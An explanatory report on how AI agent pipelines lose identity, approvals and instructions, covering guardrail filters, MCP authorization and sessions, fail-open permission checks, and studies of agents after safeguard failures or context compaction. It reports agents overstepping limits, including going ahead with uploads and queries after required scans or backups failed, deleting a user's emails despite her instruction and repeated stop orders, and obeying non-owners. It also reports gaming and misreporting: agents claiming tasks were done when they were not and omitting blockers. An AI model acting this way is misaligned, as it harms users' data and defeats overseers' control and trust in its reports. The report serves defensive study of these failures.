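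A single passage caused most of the effect, so length is probably not the main cause. Randomly chosen passages also caused flips, though often fewer than relevant ones. A different search method lowered the flip rates, but many flips remained.

Two simple remedies helped only a little. Telling the filters to ignore retrieved documents reduced flips for all five output filters and three of the five input filters. But for four of the input filters, a larger share of the remaining flips went from right to wrong. Letting the larger GPT-oss model reason for longer cut its flip rate by about 0.5 percentage points on questions and 1.5 on answers. The smaller GPT-oss model reached its output limit and gave no verdict in about 20% of cases. The researchers left the smaller model out of that comparison, but an operator would have to decide whether to allow or block those messages.

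The study did not test the hosted filters from Microsoft, AWS or Google, and it took its passages only from Wikipedia, but it shows that giving a filter more context can make its verdict worse. Checking only the user's question, as AWS suggests for trusted sources, would avoid these flips. But it would leave instructions planted in the documents unchecked, so the customer's PDF needs a separate check.

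### When the conversation is missing

Some messages are harmful only in the context of earlier ones. But Google Cloud's *Sanitize prompts and responses* tells developers to send Model Armor only the latest user message. According to Microsoft's 2024 documentation, Azure's input filter also checked the latest user message for harmful content.

*DailySafe* (2026), a test of how AI models handle everyday risks, shows how much an earlier message can matter. One part of the test used 60 conversations, each in two versions that differed in a single earlier user message and ended with the same request. In one example, a garage has a clearance of 2.10 metres, and the user's vehicle is either 2.26 or 2.00 metres tall. Four models answered each version three times, and Claude Opus 5.5 judged whether they supported the user's plan.

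| Model | Supported the plan when it was risky | Supported the plan when it was safe |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 17.2% | 85.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 3.3% | 73.3% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 6.7% | 71.1% |
| Kimi-K3 | 12.2% | 84.4% |

The models had the full conversation and usually distinguished the two versions. A filter that receives only the final request gets the same input for both, so if it always gives the same verdict for the same input, it must be wrong about one version in every pair. *DailySafe* tested models, not filters, and a hate speech filter doesn't need details like the height of a garage. But a check on an agent's upload may well need a record that the agent opened a second customer's file ten messages earlier.

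LiteLLM's Gray Swan adapter normally sends Cygnal the conversation along with the answer to be checked, so that Cygnal can judge whether earlier messages justify a tool call. If LiteLLM cannot read the conversation, it sends the answer alone. Cygnal can still return a valid score, but the score itself would not show that the history was missing.

A filter that receives the whole conversation can still misjudge it. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) compared such filters by AUROC, which is roughly the probability that a filter ranks a randomly chosen harmful conversation above a harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Llama Guard 3 scored close to 1.0 on artificial conversations but only 0.695 on conversations written by people. Qwen3Guard scored 0.997 on the same human-written conversations, so the history was useful to a filter that could interpret it. The Llama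 Guard 3 model tested was a small version with about a billion parameters, and larger versions may do better.

### False blocks and looser settings

Filters also block legitimate messages. In *Azure OpenAI API*, a post on Microsoft's support forum, dw-eastwind (2026) reported that Azure's filter rejected a routine product search in a quotation system for industrial safety equipment. In November 2025, Müller reported that the filter's self-harm category was blocking transcripts of therapy sessions, although the users were licensed clinicians who had to document what patients told them. *False Positives in Azure OpenAI Content Filtering* found that the filter blocked harmless phrases much more often in French than in English.

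These complaints show why customers want looser filters, but they are individual cases and can't be used to estimate how often false blocks occur. Müller had already asked Microsoft for an exception, and the person who posted about French had tried adjusting the filter settings. In the therapy case, the filter lacked information about the users' profession and purpose. A filter that scores only the words of a transcript cannot distinguish a clinician's record from a message by someone in danger.

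As of November 2025, Azure customers could raise the filter's threshold on configurable models so that it blocked only high-severity content. They needed Microsoft's approval to turn the filter off or to use the "annotate only" setting, which blocks nothing but still returns the scores. Operators can use those scores to see which messages a stricter filter would have stopped, but they have no score to review for a message that passed during an outage.

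## Where do agent frameworks lose the identity, session or approval behind an action?

The sales employee's upload request passes through the application that runs the agent, the agent's client software, a tool server and a storage service before it reaches the customer's folder. *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue* (Bhushan, 2026) describes a similar chain and argues that authorization context can disappear wherever a request passes from one system to another.

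Each program can check only the facts that reach it:

| Step | Facts that should arrive | One way to lose them |
|---|---|---|
| Employee to application | Who is asking | A scheduled job starts the agent and nobody has logged in |
| Application to agent's client | The employee, the session and the manager's approval | The application starts the agent under its own account |
| Client to tool server | The same, plus which agent is calling | The server does not require authorization |
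| Tool server to storage service | The employee and the tool server | The server uses one account for everybody |

### How an employee turns into a service account

The simplest way to connect a tool server to the storage service is to give the server one account that can write to every customer's folder. The server then uses this account for every call, no matter who requested it. If the storage service allows only members of the account team to write to the folder, it now checks the service account, which never changes teams, instead of the requester. The identity field contains a valid value, so the requester's missing identity goes unnoticed.

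This leaves the tool server as the last program that could check the employee's rights, and no program checks them if the server's developers assume that the storage service does.

MCP forbids the obvious remedy, which is for the tool server to forward the employee's own token. According to Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices*, forwarding tokens can bypass controls such as rate limits, and the storage service's logs may attribute a request to the wrong source. A shared service account identifies the server that made the call but hides the employee, and forwarding the token would reverse the problem.

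Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) requires the tool server to use a separate token issued by the storage service's own authorization server, instead of forwarding the one it received. The rule doesn't specify whether the new token should represent the employee or the tool server, so a server with one shared account can comply. In a blog post about an earlier version of the specification, peteski22 (2025) complained that the specification banned forwarding without offering a standard alternative, and that even official implementations could not follow the recommended practice.

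Bhushan advises recording the person, the agent and the running program separately in every authorization log. At each step, the system should exchange a broad token for a narrower, short-lived one, so that no tool has more authority than the agent that called it. For the upload, the storage service would receive a token that names the employee and the agent and permits writing to this customer's folder for a few minutes.

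Authorization is optional in MCP, according to Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026). If a server on the web supports it, the client must send a token with every request. A local server, which runs on the same machine as the agent and communicates with it directly, should instead take its credentials from the environment it was started in. On an employee's laptop, those are probably the employee's own credentials. If a company runs the agent on a shared machine, this arrangement can give every employee the same identity.

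MCP recommends, but doesn't require, that clients name themselves in each request, and the name is self-reported. In *The New MCP Roadmap*, Soria Parra and Delimarsky (2026), MCP's two lead maintainers, acknowledge that its authorization assumes a person who approves access in a browser. More and more callers are agents that run in the cloud for an absent user, or that hand part of their task to other agents. The maintainers want a standard way for servers to recognise such agents, to replace pasted keys and long-lived tokens.

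Even complete identity information doesn't show that the employee asked for this particular upload. Bhushan cites a cybersecurity challenge that the UK AI Security Institute ran 122 times with several models. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, including an attempt to add malicious code to a public software project. Bhushan says the test environment let the agents do more than their task required, and that they did not break out of it. A check could refuse such actions only if it had the task to compare them against, so Bhushan wants the original instruction passed down the chain along with the identities.

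### MCP without sessions

If the company blocks uploads once the agent has opened a second customer's file, the check needs the session to find the earlier calls.

Until recently, MCP had its own sessions. In the November 2025 version, the client and server began with an opening exchange in which the server could issue a session ID, and the client then repeated that ID in every request. The version of 28 July 2026 removed both the exchange and the ID (Model Context Protocol, 2026). This is the current version, since *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP* (Delimarsky and Soria Parra, 2026) sets 30 March 2027 as the target for the next one.

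The design changed because the old one was hard to scale. Large services run many copies of a tool server, and a client had to keep returning to the copy that had issued its session number, with a shared store of sessions behind the copies. Now any copy can answer any request. The change moves the handling of application state, retries and monitoring to other layers, according to InfoQ's *Stateless MCP Removes Session Affinity Requirements for AWS Server Deployments* (2026).

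A server that needs to keep information between calls now creates a "handle", such as a shopping basket number, and the model passes it back as an argument in later calls. Model Context Protocol (2026) argued in its release candidate announcement that this is often more powerful than a hidden session number, because the model can see the handle and use it across several tools.

But a guardrail may then depend on the model to pass the handle, and the model can omit it or supply the wrong one. The server's developer decides what happens next. If the code starts a new, empty history when no handle arrives, the rule about a second customer's file won't detect a violation and will allow the upload. If the code rejects the call, the upload fails closed.

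A handle also identifies a piece of work, not a person. The *Security Best Practices* page therefore forbids servers to treat possession of a handle as proof of identity. It recommends storing each handle with a user ID from a verified token, so that nobody else can use it. Authorization and handles are both optional features, and a server that uses handles without authorization has no verified user ID to store, so it can't protect them this way.

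MCP clients could previously ask a server for a list of long-running tasks. Once sessions were gone, the server could not safely limit the list to the requesting client's tasks, so MCP's designers removed the request.

The July version also requires clients on the web to put the tool's name in a header, a short label in front of the message. The final release announcement from Model Context Protocol (2026) presents this as a way for gateways to authorize calls without parsing their contents. A gateway that reads only the header can tell that the agent is trying to upload something, but not which file or to which folder, so it lacks most of the facts that the upload policy needs. The server must reject a request whose header and contents don't match. Otherwise, a gateway could approve one tool while the server ran another.

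Some guardrails don't use the history even when it is available. Microsoft said in April 2026 that its Agent Governance Toolkit judged each tool call separately and could not yet connect a series of individually allowed calls. The rule about the second customer's file would require connecting calls this way.

### Two missing fields in the MCP login

Before an agent can use a protected tool server, its client usually sends the user to an authorization server to log in and approve access. The authorization server sends back a one-time code, which the client exchanges for a token. MCP's rules for this exchange specify what the client must do when certain information is missing, and the requirements for two fields are opposite.

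The first field names the issuer, the authorization server that produced the response. An agent's client may use many authorization servers, and a malicious one could try to obtain a code that a legitimate one issued. To prevent this, the client records which server it sent the user to and checks that the issuer in the response matches. An authorization server's published settings can state that it will always include the issuer.

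| Did the server announce the field? | Is the issuer in the response? | What the client must do |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Compare it with the record |
| Yes | No | Reject the response |
| No | Yes | Compare it with the record |
| No | No | **Proceed** |

In the last row, the check fails open because it cannot run and the login continues anyway. The specification only recommends that authorization servers send the issuer, and a client that required it would presumably lock users out of every service that hasn't adopted the field. The maintainers expect to make the issuer compulsory in a future version and have clients reject responses without it. Until then, the client relies on a server's announcement that it sends the issuer to tell whether a missing one was lost or never sent.

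The second field lists the PKCE methods that the authorization server supports. PKCE ensures that only the client that began a login can use the resulting code. The client must check the server's published settings for this list and must refuse to continue if it is absent.

This rule fails closed, and it will sometimes refuse an authorization server that supports PKCE. OpenID Connect Discovery, one of the two standards for publishing these settings, does not define the field, so a server could fully comply with that standard and still be unusable with MCP. The MCP specification therefore requires servers that use OpenID Connect Discovery to add the field.

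### Approvals that come loose from the action

An approval covers a particular action, and a program that stores or forwards the approval can lose track of which action it covers. This can happen with MCP's new way of asking the user for confirmation. Suppose a tool needs permission to delete three files. The server used to hold a connection open while it waited for the answer. Now it ends its reply with the question and, if needed, a block of data recording its progress. The client asks the user, then resends the original call with the answer and the data attached. Any copy of the server can handle this second call, including one that never asked the question.

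A "yes" in the second call therefore shows approval only if the server can match it to the question and to the files the call now names. If the agent has since changed the list of files, a check that looks only for a "yes" would let the server delete files the user never saw. This is the same problem as the approval of yesterday's draft, but with a gap of seconds instead of a day. MCP does guard against unprompted questions, since a server may now ask the user something only while processing a client request.

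If the connection breaks before the server's reply arrives, the client must resend the call as a new request with a new number. An approval filed under the old number no longer matches, so a strict server would have to ask the user again. If the first call had already finished and the server doesn't recognise the second as a repeat, the company could end up with two uploads when the user approved only one.

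Systems can also lose track of which client a user approved. Some tool servers connect many agent clients to an outside service using a single client ID. Once a user approves access for one client, the outside service may record only that the user accepted that ID. It can then skip the consent screen for another client that the user has never approved. The *Security Best Practices* page requires the tool server to keep its own record of which clients each user has approved, and to check this record before contacting the outside service.

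In August 2026, security researchers disclosed a group of flaws, named CoreBreak, in AWS, Google and Vercel software that runs tools for agents. The software did not verify that a request or an approval came from the right source. All three vendors fixed their flaws. According to AWS's *CVE-2026-18830* (2026), AWS made its fix inside the service, and customers did not need to do anything. NVD's *CVE-2026-18236* (2026) includes Google's description of its flaw, and OSV's *CVE-2026-18236* (2026) lists the fix. NVD's *CVE-2026-64650* and INCIBE's *CVE-2026-64651* (2026) list the corrected versions of Vercel's two packages as 1.0.29 and 1.0.28.

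### gptme: the editor that did not answer

The open-source agent gptme went ahead with an action even though the approval never arrived. When gptme works inside a code editor, such as Zed or one from JetBrains, it uses the Agent Client Protocol to ask the editor for permission before running a shell command or writing a file.

*Fail-Closed* (Bob, March 2026) reported that three code paths handled a failed request in the same way. Each caught every error, logged a warning that ended in "auto-allowing", and returned "true". This happened whether the editor took too long, sent back something unreadable or lost its connection halfway. If the editor's side stayed down, the agent could use all its tools without restriction.

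The fix changed the answer from "true" to "false" in all three places, and the log message now ends in "denying for safety".

| Situation | Before the fix | After the fix |
|---|---|---|
| The editor refuses | Block | Block |
| The request times out, breaks off or gets an unreadable answer | Allow, with a warning | Block, with a warning |
| gptme runs without an editor connection | Allow | Allow |

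One of the tests for this code was named `test_permission_request_exception_auto_allows`. Somebody had evidently decided that the action should proceed after an error, and written a test to enforce this. The test would have failed if another programmer had corrected the behaviour without knowing about the test. The fix changed the end of the test's name to `denies`.

Bob rejects three arguments that lead people to write such code. The first is that users may want the agent to keep running, but he replies that they also want to keep their files. The second is that refusals after every error would be annoying. He replies that this is true only if errors are frequent, in which case the developers should make the permission system more reliable. The third is that the user might be watching, but he points out that people install permission systems because they don't watch every action. The second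 reply is the most open to dispute, since the people who use an agent often can't repair the program that answers its requests.

In the last row of the table, the old behaviour is kept for people who use gptme without an editor. They never set up a permission system, so they have no permission check that could fail. This is reasonable, but the program must distinguish "no editor configured" from "the editor's configuration has gone missing", and a fault that erased the configuration could make the two look alike. MCP's issuer rule depends on a similar distinction, which is possible because the server announces the field in advance.

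Bob reports no harm from the bug. Bob also guesses that most agent frameworks with a permission system contain the same bug, but examined only gptme.

### Cisco DefenseClaw: three settings for failure

Cisco's DefenseClaw leaves the choice to the operator. It adds hooks to coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex. A hook is a script that the coding agent runs at a fixed point, for instance just before a tool call. DefenseClaw's hooks ask a separate program, the gateway, whether the tool call or prompt may go ahead. Cisco AI Defense's *Fail modes* explains three settings for the cases in which the hook doesn't get a usable answer:

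| Setting | Failure it covers | Default |
|---|---|---|
| `guardrail.hook_fail_mode` | The gateway rejects the hook's request as faulty, or sends an answer that is unreadable or names no action | Open |
| `DEFENSECLAW_STRICT_AVAILABILITY` | The hook cannot reach the gateway, or the gateway reports an internal error | Unset, which allows the action |
| `DEFENSECLAW_FAIL_MODE` | The same failures as the first setting, but only for agents started from one command-line shell | Unset, so the first setting applies |

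By default, the guardrail therefore fails open in both situations. The hook prints a warning each time, and after a bad answer it also adds an entry to a file of hook failures. Agentgateway instead rejects the call by default in both.

Cisco separates the two kinds of failure because they tend to have different causes. An unreachable gateway may just be restarting, and Cisco considers it worse to disable a developer's tools for that than to miss a few checks. An unusable answer probably means a misconfiguration, which the operator "should hear about loudly". Cisco points out that blocking the action would make sure of that, but still recommends the open setting in most cases. A printed warning is easy to miss when an agent is working on its own.

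Cisco's recommendations depend on where the agent runs. For developers' laptops, automated build systems and ordinary production systems, it advises letting the agent continue whether the gateway is down or gives a bad answer. For a stricter production system that serves one customer, it advises blocking only after bad answers, so the agent can still take any action while the gateway is down. It advises blocking in both situations only for regulated systems that serve several customers and cannot miss an inspection. Operators of these systems need an alarm for gateway outages, because even a brief restart will stop the agent.

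For the middle group, it matters that an internal error in the gateway counts as an outage, even though the gateway did send a reply. If a tool call causes such an error, the call goes through even with the first setting on "closed".

The second and third settings can themselves go missing because they are environment variables, which a program receives from the shell that starts it. A company might set `DEFENSECLAW_STRICT_AVAILABILITY` in its developers' usual shell, then start an agent from a scheduled job that doesn't have it. DefenseClaw treats the absent variable as permission to continue during an outage, so the scheduled agent would run under the looser rule while the company believed the strict one was in force.

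The hook scripts do not read two older settings, `claude_code.fail_mode` and `codex.fail_mode`, which default to "closed" and can still be changed in DefenseClaw's configuration editor. Someone who checks the configuration file to find out what happens after a bad answer could see "closed" next to the coding agent's name and conclude that the hooks block actions, when they still allow them. Cisco warns about this in its documentation and labels the old settings in the editor.

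None of these settings helps if the hook script crashes, because the script is what applies them. DefenseClaw's scripts block an action by ending with exit code 2, which the coding agent reads. A script that crashes first may return a different code or never finish, leaving the coding agent to decide whether to run the tool call. If the agent blocks only on code 2, the call proceeds, whatever the operator chose in DefenseClaw.

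## What does an agent do when a required check fails or drops out of its memory?

In gptme, a bug let an action through when the permission request failed. A model can cause the same result in a program without such a bug. For example, a model may be instructed to run a scan before an upload. If the scanner is down and no gateway blocks the upload, the model chooses what to do after reading the error message, and it may retry the scan or go ahead with the upload. In a long session, the model may no longer have the instruction to scan because the surrounding software has shortened the conversation.

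### Twelve tasks with a broken safeguard

In *The Detour Is the Danger*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) tested what agents do when a safeguard stops working. They gave seven models 12 tasks in a working test environment with MCP tools and "skills", which are written procedures that an agent can load. Each procedure required a safeguard before a sensitive action, but nothing outside the model enforced it. The agent had to back up a file before changing it, scan a file and confirm authorization before uploading it, or validate access before querying a database.

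The researchers ran the tasks with every service working, with random faults, and with faults aimed at the service that provided the safeguard. They checked each run for protection loss by inspecting the changed files, received uploads and executed queries rather than relying on the agent's own account. Of the 756 runs, 747 ended normally.

| Condition | Runs | Protection loss | Loss that followed a fault | Other losses |
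|---|---|---|---|---|
| No faults | 251 | 84 (33.5%) | None | 84 (33.5%) |
| Random faults | 247 | 92 (37.2%) | 9 (3.6%) | 83 (33.6%) |
| Targeted faults | 249 | 123 (49.4%) | 41 (16.5%) | 82 (32.9%) |

The last column, which is the difference between the two before it, barely changes. In about a third of runs, the agent carried out the sensitive action unprotected for reasons unrelated to a fault. Only 41 of the 123 losses in the targeted condition followed a fault, but without the fault-free runs, all 123 could easily be blamed on broken services. The random and targeted conditions should also be compared with care, because agents met faults at different rates in each.

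A test that counted only protection lost after a fault would give both GPT-4.1 mini and DeepSeek Flash a perfect score, because neither lost protection after a targeted fault. But GPT-4.1 mini skipped the safeguard from the start in 25 of its 36 targeted runs and completed no tasks with the protection in place, while DeepSeek Flash kept the protection in all 36 of its runs.

Three models account for almost all of the increase in protection loss under targeted faults. Compared with the fault-free runs, the rate rose by 58.3 percentage points for Qwen Plus, 27.8 for GPT-4o mini and 22.2 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Database queries were affected most, with protection lost in 22.2% of targeted-fault runs, compared with 17.9% for uploads and 9.5% for file changes.

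Of the 50 runs that lost protection after a fault, 39 still finished the task. If the agent in the earlier example behaved this way, the customer would receive the report on time and the sales employee would have no reason to suspect that the scan never happened.

The samples are small. Each model had 36 runs per condition, and each task had about 21, so a single run changes a task's rate by almost five percentage points. Several of the models are also old (GPT-4o mini and the two Qwen series date from 2024, and the GPT-4.1 models from 2025), so the rates are a poor guide to what the best models of late 2026 would do. But age only partly explains the results, since DeepSeek V4 Pro came out in 2026 and was among the three models that got clearly worse. The researchers also did not look for the strongest safety instructions, which might have lowered the rates.

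### Clearer warnings did not reliably help

Ma and colleagues ran a second experiment, with four of the models and 1,296 runs, to test whether the agents went ahead because they did not understand that the safeguard had failed. They varied the number of failures, the status the agent received, and whether the agent could obtain signed evidence from the host system about what had happened.

The wording of the status made little difference. Agents lost protection after a fault in 43 of 143 runs when the status was an explicit failure, 44 of 143 when it was "incomplete", and 48 of 142 when it was "unknown".

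When the status was "unknown", signed evidence reduced DeepSeek Flash's losses from 6 of 36 runs to none, but GPT-4o mini did about equally badly with it (12 of 36 runs) and without it (13 of 34). In 68 runs, the agent used a tool to verify the signed evidence, learned that the safeguard had not succeeded, and went ahead with the unprotected operation anyway.

DeepSeek V4 Pro lost protection more often when failures were repeated, in 7 of 36 runs when the service failed once, 16 when it failed twice and 20 when it failed three times. Qwen Plus showed no such trend, with 13, 10 and 11 losses. When the service failed three times, all 11 of Qwen Plus's losses came after the first failure, so it had probably stopped using the safeguard before the later failures could have any effect.

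Every loss followed a new response that the model produced after it received the failure message. None happened because the model had requested the scan and the upload at the same time, which could have started the upload before the scan failed. The model treated the failure as an obstacle to the task when it should have treated it as a reason to stop. Of the 314 runs with losses after a fault, 284 ended with the task complete.

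### A gate outside the model

The third experiment added a gate, called ARGUS, between the agent and its sensitive actions. ARGUS stores the conditions for each action outside the conversation and checks them immediately before the action takes effect. The agent can't remove a condition by switching to another tool.

The agent can, however, satisfy the condition in another way. If the backup service is down, an ordinary copy of the file is enough if it is identical to the original and the agent makes it before changing anything. For an upload, the gate ties the evidence to the user, the file's path and contents, and the destination. A scan of yesterday's draft would not count for today's, because the contents would not match.

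Ma and colleagues compared three setups in 864 runs with four models. Half of the runs included faults. The first setup had no gate. The second had a gate that blocked unprotected actions and returned a generic refusal. The third used the same gate and also gave the agent trusted guidance on how to meet the missing conditions. The agent had the same recovery tools in all three.

None of the 97 protection losses occurred in the 576 runs with the gate. The researchers point out that a gate should achieve this if it covers every route to a sensitive action. The result confirms that the gate worked in the test environment, but a company that installed one would still have to make sure that none of its tools could reach the storage service by another route.

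Without the gate, DeepSeek V4 Pro finished all 36 tasks in which the safeguard failed, but only 19 of them with protection. Qwen Plus finished 30, 7 of them with protection. The gate prevented these losses of protection, but when it blocked without giving guidance, GPT-4o mini finished only 9 of 35 tasks. Adding guidance raised that to 21 of 33, and raised DeepSeek Flash from 28 of 36 to all 35. DeepSeek V4 Pro finished almost all its tasks with blocking alone, and Qwen Plus gained only a little from the guidance. The statistical evidence for DeepSeek Flash's improvement is fairly strong, but the confidence interval for GPT-4o mini reaches zero, so its gain could be due to chance.

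ARGUS can also test an agent's recovery plan on copies of the files before allowing it. Agents carried out only 21 such plans in the experiment, so the guidance and the firm refusal probably produced most of ARGUS's effect.

A further test looked at authorization that changes after the agent has made its plan. It used 448 scripted cases, with no model involved, and added payments to the other types of task. One version of the gate kept using the authorization from the start of the session. It accepted all 112 final actions in cases where the authorization had since expired or been revoked or changed, or where the authorization service had become unavailable. A second version checked again at the moment of each action and refused all 112, but still let the agent recover in cases where the authorization remained valid.

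### An inbox and a lost instruction

The agents described so far had their instructions and did not follow them, but an agent can also lose an instruction. A model can process only a limited amount of text at a time, known as its context window. When a session approaches that limit, the agent's software usually has a model summarise the conversation, then discards the original and continues from the summary, a process called compaction. If the summary leaves out "scan before uploading", the new context contains no trace of the rule.

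The best-known case became public on 23 February 2026. Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, had connected an OpenClaw agent to her email. In posts that Willison (2026) reproduced, she wrote that she had asked the agent to suggest what to archive or delete and told it "don't action until I tell you to". This had worked on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, and she wrote that the agent lost her instruction in the process and began deleting emails. A screenshot shows her telling it to stop at 6:01, 6:02 and 6:03 while it carried on. She could not stop it from her phone and had to run to her computer.

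The main facts come from Yue, but accounts of the damage differ. *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* (Goldman, 2026) reported that the agent deleted her entire inbox, while the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* records only that the agent reportedly tried to delete her emails.

Yue also blames compaction, but she was not certain that it fully explained what happened. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, she had earlier removed every "be proactive" instruction she could find in the agent's files and thought she might have missed one. Losing an earlier instruction also would not explain why the agent ignored three new ones.

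*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes an OpenClaw feature that might have helped. Just before compaction, OpenClaw prompts the agent to save important information to its memory files. But the agent has to recognise that an instruction from the start of the session is still important.

### Testing the explanation

*Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation with OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b. The agent could list, read and delete emails, and the user asked it to suggest emails to delete but not delete any until told. When the conversation passed 100,000 tokens, or pieces of words, the software compacted it. The user then sent a message such as "continue", which did not authorize any deletions.

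The agent deleted nothing before compaction in any of the 100 sessions. Afterwards it deleted emails without approval in 30.

| Did the summary keep the instruction? | Sessions | Sessions with deletions |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 25 | 2 |
| No | 75 | 28 |

This supports Yue's explanation, though it can't confirm what happened in her inbox. The agent lost the instruction more often than it deleted anything, since it made no deletions in 47 of the 75 sessions without the instruction.

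Restating the instruction in the first message after compaction reduced the number of sessions with deletions from 30 to 13. Some deletions may have continued because the agent still had the same summary. One summary had turned a request for suggestions into the task of deleting promotional and spam emails, which would conflict with the restated instruction.

*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) tested seven models in 1,323 runs on rules a company might give an agent, such as a ban on sending email outside the company. No model broke the rule when it was in full view. After compaction, the models broke it in 30% of runs. The rate ranged from 0% for GLM-5.1 to 59% for DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi-K2.5.

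Chen tested whether the missing rule caused the violations by comparing runs whose summaries kept the rule with runs whose summaries lost it. Agents broke the rule in none of the 90 runs that kept it and in 38% of the 315 runs that lost it. These counts include runs in which Chen deliberately interfered with the summary. A cleaner test used GLM-5.1 and a summary written without the rule. The model broke the rule in 60% of runs, and in none when Chen put the rule back into the same summary. GLM-5.1 also obeyed the rule in a long conversation without compaction, so length alone did not cause the violations.

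Chen then had one model write the summary and another act on it. The table gives the share of runs that broke the rule:

| Summary written by | DeepSeek acts | GLM acts | Claude acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 93% | 53% | 33% |
| GLM | 13% | 7% | 7% |
| Claude | 60% | 53% | 47% |

Chen concludes that the model writing the summary drives the failure. That model matters a great deal, since GLM-5.1 looked safe only when it worked from its own summaries. But the failure rate also depends on the acting model, ranging from 33% to 93% when DeepSeek wrote the summaries. Each figure comes from only 15 runs.

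Compaction raised violations of company rules by 50 percentage points, but raised violations of general safety norms, such as not disclosing a customer's social security number, by only 6. Models often refuse requests that would violate these norms even when no instruction tells them to. A rule that reports need a scan before upload belongs with the company rules, because no model would follow it without being told.

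Chen deliberately kept the summaries short, which probably makes these rates higher than they would be in many products. When Chen cut the word limit from 300 to 15, the share of summaries that kept the rule fell from 88% to 23%, and the violation rate rose from 7% to 28%.

### How often summaries drop instructions

Studies differ widely on how many instructions survive when a conversation is summarized. Wang and colleagues inserted 15 different instructions into long conversations and found that the summaries kept 17% on average. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) studied 44 real sessions between programmers and a coding agent and found that the summaries kept 81% of the 269 constraints users had given.

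Part of the gap comes from the test design. Wang and colleagues mostly used smaller models to write the summaries, and they put the instructions into conversations about other things, where an unrelated rule is easy to leave out. But they also tested 126 constraints that occurred naturally in coding tasks, and no method kept more than 28.6% of those, so the choice of model and the length of the conversation matter as well. In one of their datasets, summaries of 10,000-token conversations kept up to about 90% of instructions, and the share fell as the conversations grew.

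In the real sessions, summaries dropped 6.2% of the requirements about what to build, but 35.9% of the instructions about how to work and 36.8% of those about what to leave alone. Salle and colleagues suggest that a model writing a summary keeps what it needs to continue the task, and it doesn't need a prohibition for that. An agent can also often recover a lost requirement by reading the files of the half-finished program, but those files don't show that the user asked it not to touch something.

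Agents lose more of their rules when a session goes through several compactions, because each new summary builds on the last. Salle and colleagues measured this on a task in which agents had to recreate a program from scratch under three rules against cheating, including one against using the internet. The first summary omitted an average of 0.92 of the three rules, the tenth 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65. Claude Opus 4.6 dropped about half a rule per summary and never lost all three, while GPT-5.3-Codex dropped 2.73 per summary. These losses occurred even though the request for a summary explicitly asked the model to preserve the user's constraints.

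A developer who watched only the scores would not have noticed these losses, because earlier and more frequent compaction made no measurable difference to how well Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 did the tasks. However, the study gives no evidence that lost rules caused cheating, since the agents that cheated had started before the first compaction. The evidence that a lost instruction changes behaviour comes from the inbox experiment and from Chen.

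Newer models may do better. OpenAI says that earlier models sometimes lost track of a user's constraints when the user sent a new message partway through a task, and that GPT-6 Astra handles this better. But that claim covers only new messages, and a model that handles them well may still write a poor summary.

### Keeping the instruction out of the summary

Asking for constraints in the summary doesn't work reliably, so Wang and colleagues and Chen both tried storing them separately. Wang and colleagues used a small model to read only the user's messages and keep a list of instructions, which the software added to every summary. The list contained over 90% of the instructions in each of their three main datasets. They also tested the agent by having it choose between two answers, one of which followed the instruction. With summaries alone, it chose correctly about 54% of the time, close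 to the 50% expected from guessing. Adding the list raised this to between 93% and 96%.

Chen copied the rule back into the context after every compaction, which took about 47 tokens and reduced violations to zero in the main test. Compaction had no effect when the rule was in the system message, which holds the operator's standing instructions, because the software preserved that message. Violations rose by 50 percentage points after compaction when the same rule came from the user, and by 45 points when it came from the agent's stored memory.

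A company can put a permanent rule about scans in the system message and can also enforce it with a gate like ARGUS, which works even when the rule is missing from the conversation. Yue's instruction is harder to protect because she gave it in the middle of her work and it existed only in the conversation. A gate could have enforced it only if a program had first recognised it as a rule and recorded it.

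### Unknown requesters and missing files

An agent may also have to decide what to do when it does not know whether the person giving an order is authorized to give it. Shapira and colleagues observed this in a two-week exercise with OpenClaw agents. Each agent had an owner, an email account and access to a chat server where other people could also message it. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.6 or Kimi K2.5, with no restrictions on their tools. Twenty AI researchers used them normally and also tried to make them fail.

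In one of the study's eleven main cases, people who did not own the agents gave them orders. The agents obeyed most of these orders and disclosed 124 email records. They could see a name next to each message but had no information about what that person was authorized to do, and no other program checked.

Another agent had no tool for deleting a confidential email, so it disabled its whole email client without properly verifying that the information was gone. In several cases, agents reported completing a task when the state of the system showed they had not.

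The agents did refuse some requests, including one for help with email spoofing. The study can't provide a failure rate, because the participants were looking for failures and the researchers selected the cases. Displayed identity can also mislead agents when they deal with one another. In *Trust the Brand, Lose Control*, Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) found that agents in charge of other agents acted on a risky response in 72.0% of cases where another agent had contradicted it, and that changing the displayed labels affected which agent's response they obtained.

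More capable models do not necessarily report what was missing. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reports that the two new models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but in two tests they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers this problem under "Blocker Deception". Extra instructions in OpenAI's Codex substantially reduce it.

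Such an omission hides the failure from the user. If the agent cannot find the manager's approval, uploads the report anyway and says only that the job is done, the sales employee has no reason to ask for the approval.

### Commands and edits that fail silently

An agent can only report a failure that it can detect, and some actions go wrong without producing an error. Althoubi (2026), in *Look Before You Leap*, measured this in code edits. An agent reads a file, decides on a change and sends an edit. If the file changes between the read and the edit, the agent is working from an outdated version, and the result depends on how the edit identifies its target.

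Althoubi shifted lines or changed the indentation in 224 Python files, then applied 640 edits to them. He had determined the correct results in advance, so he could tell successful edits from those that changed the wrong place.

| How the edit identifies its target | What happened | Silent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Line numbers | Replaced the wrong lines after a shift of one line | 99.1% |
| Function name | Sometimes changed another function with the same name, even in an unchanged file | 12.7% |
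| Exact quotation of the old code | Refused if the quotation did not match | 0% |
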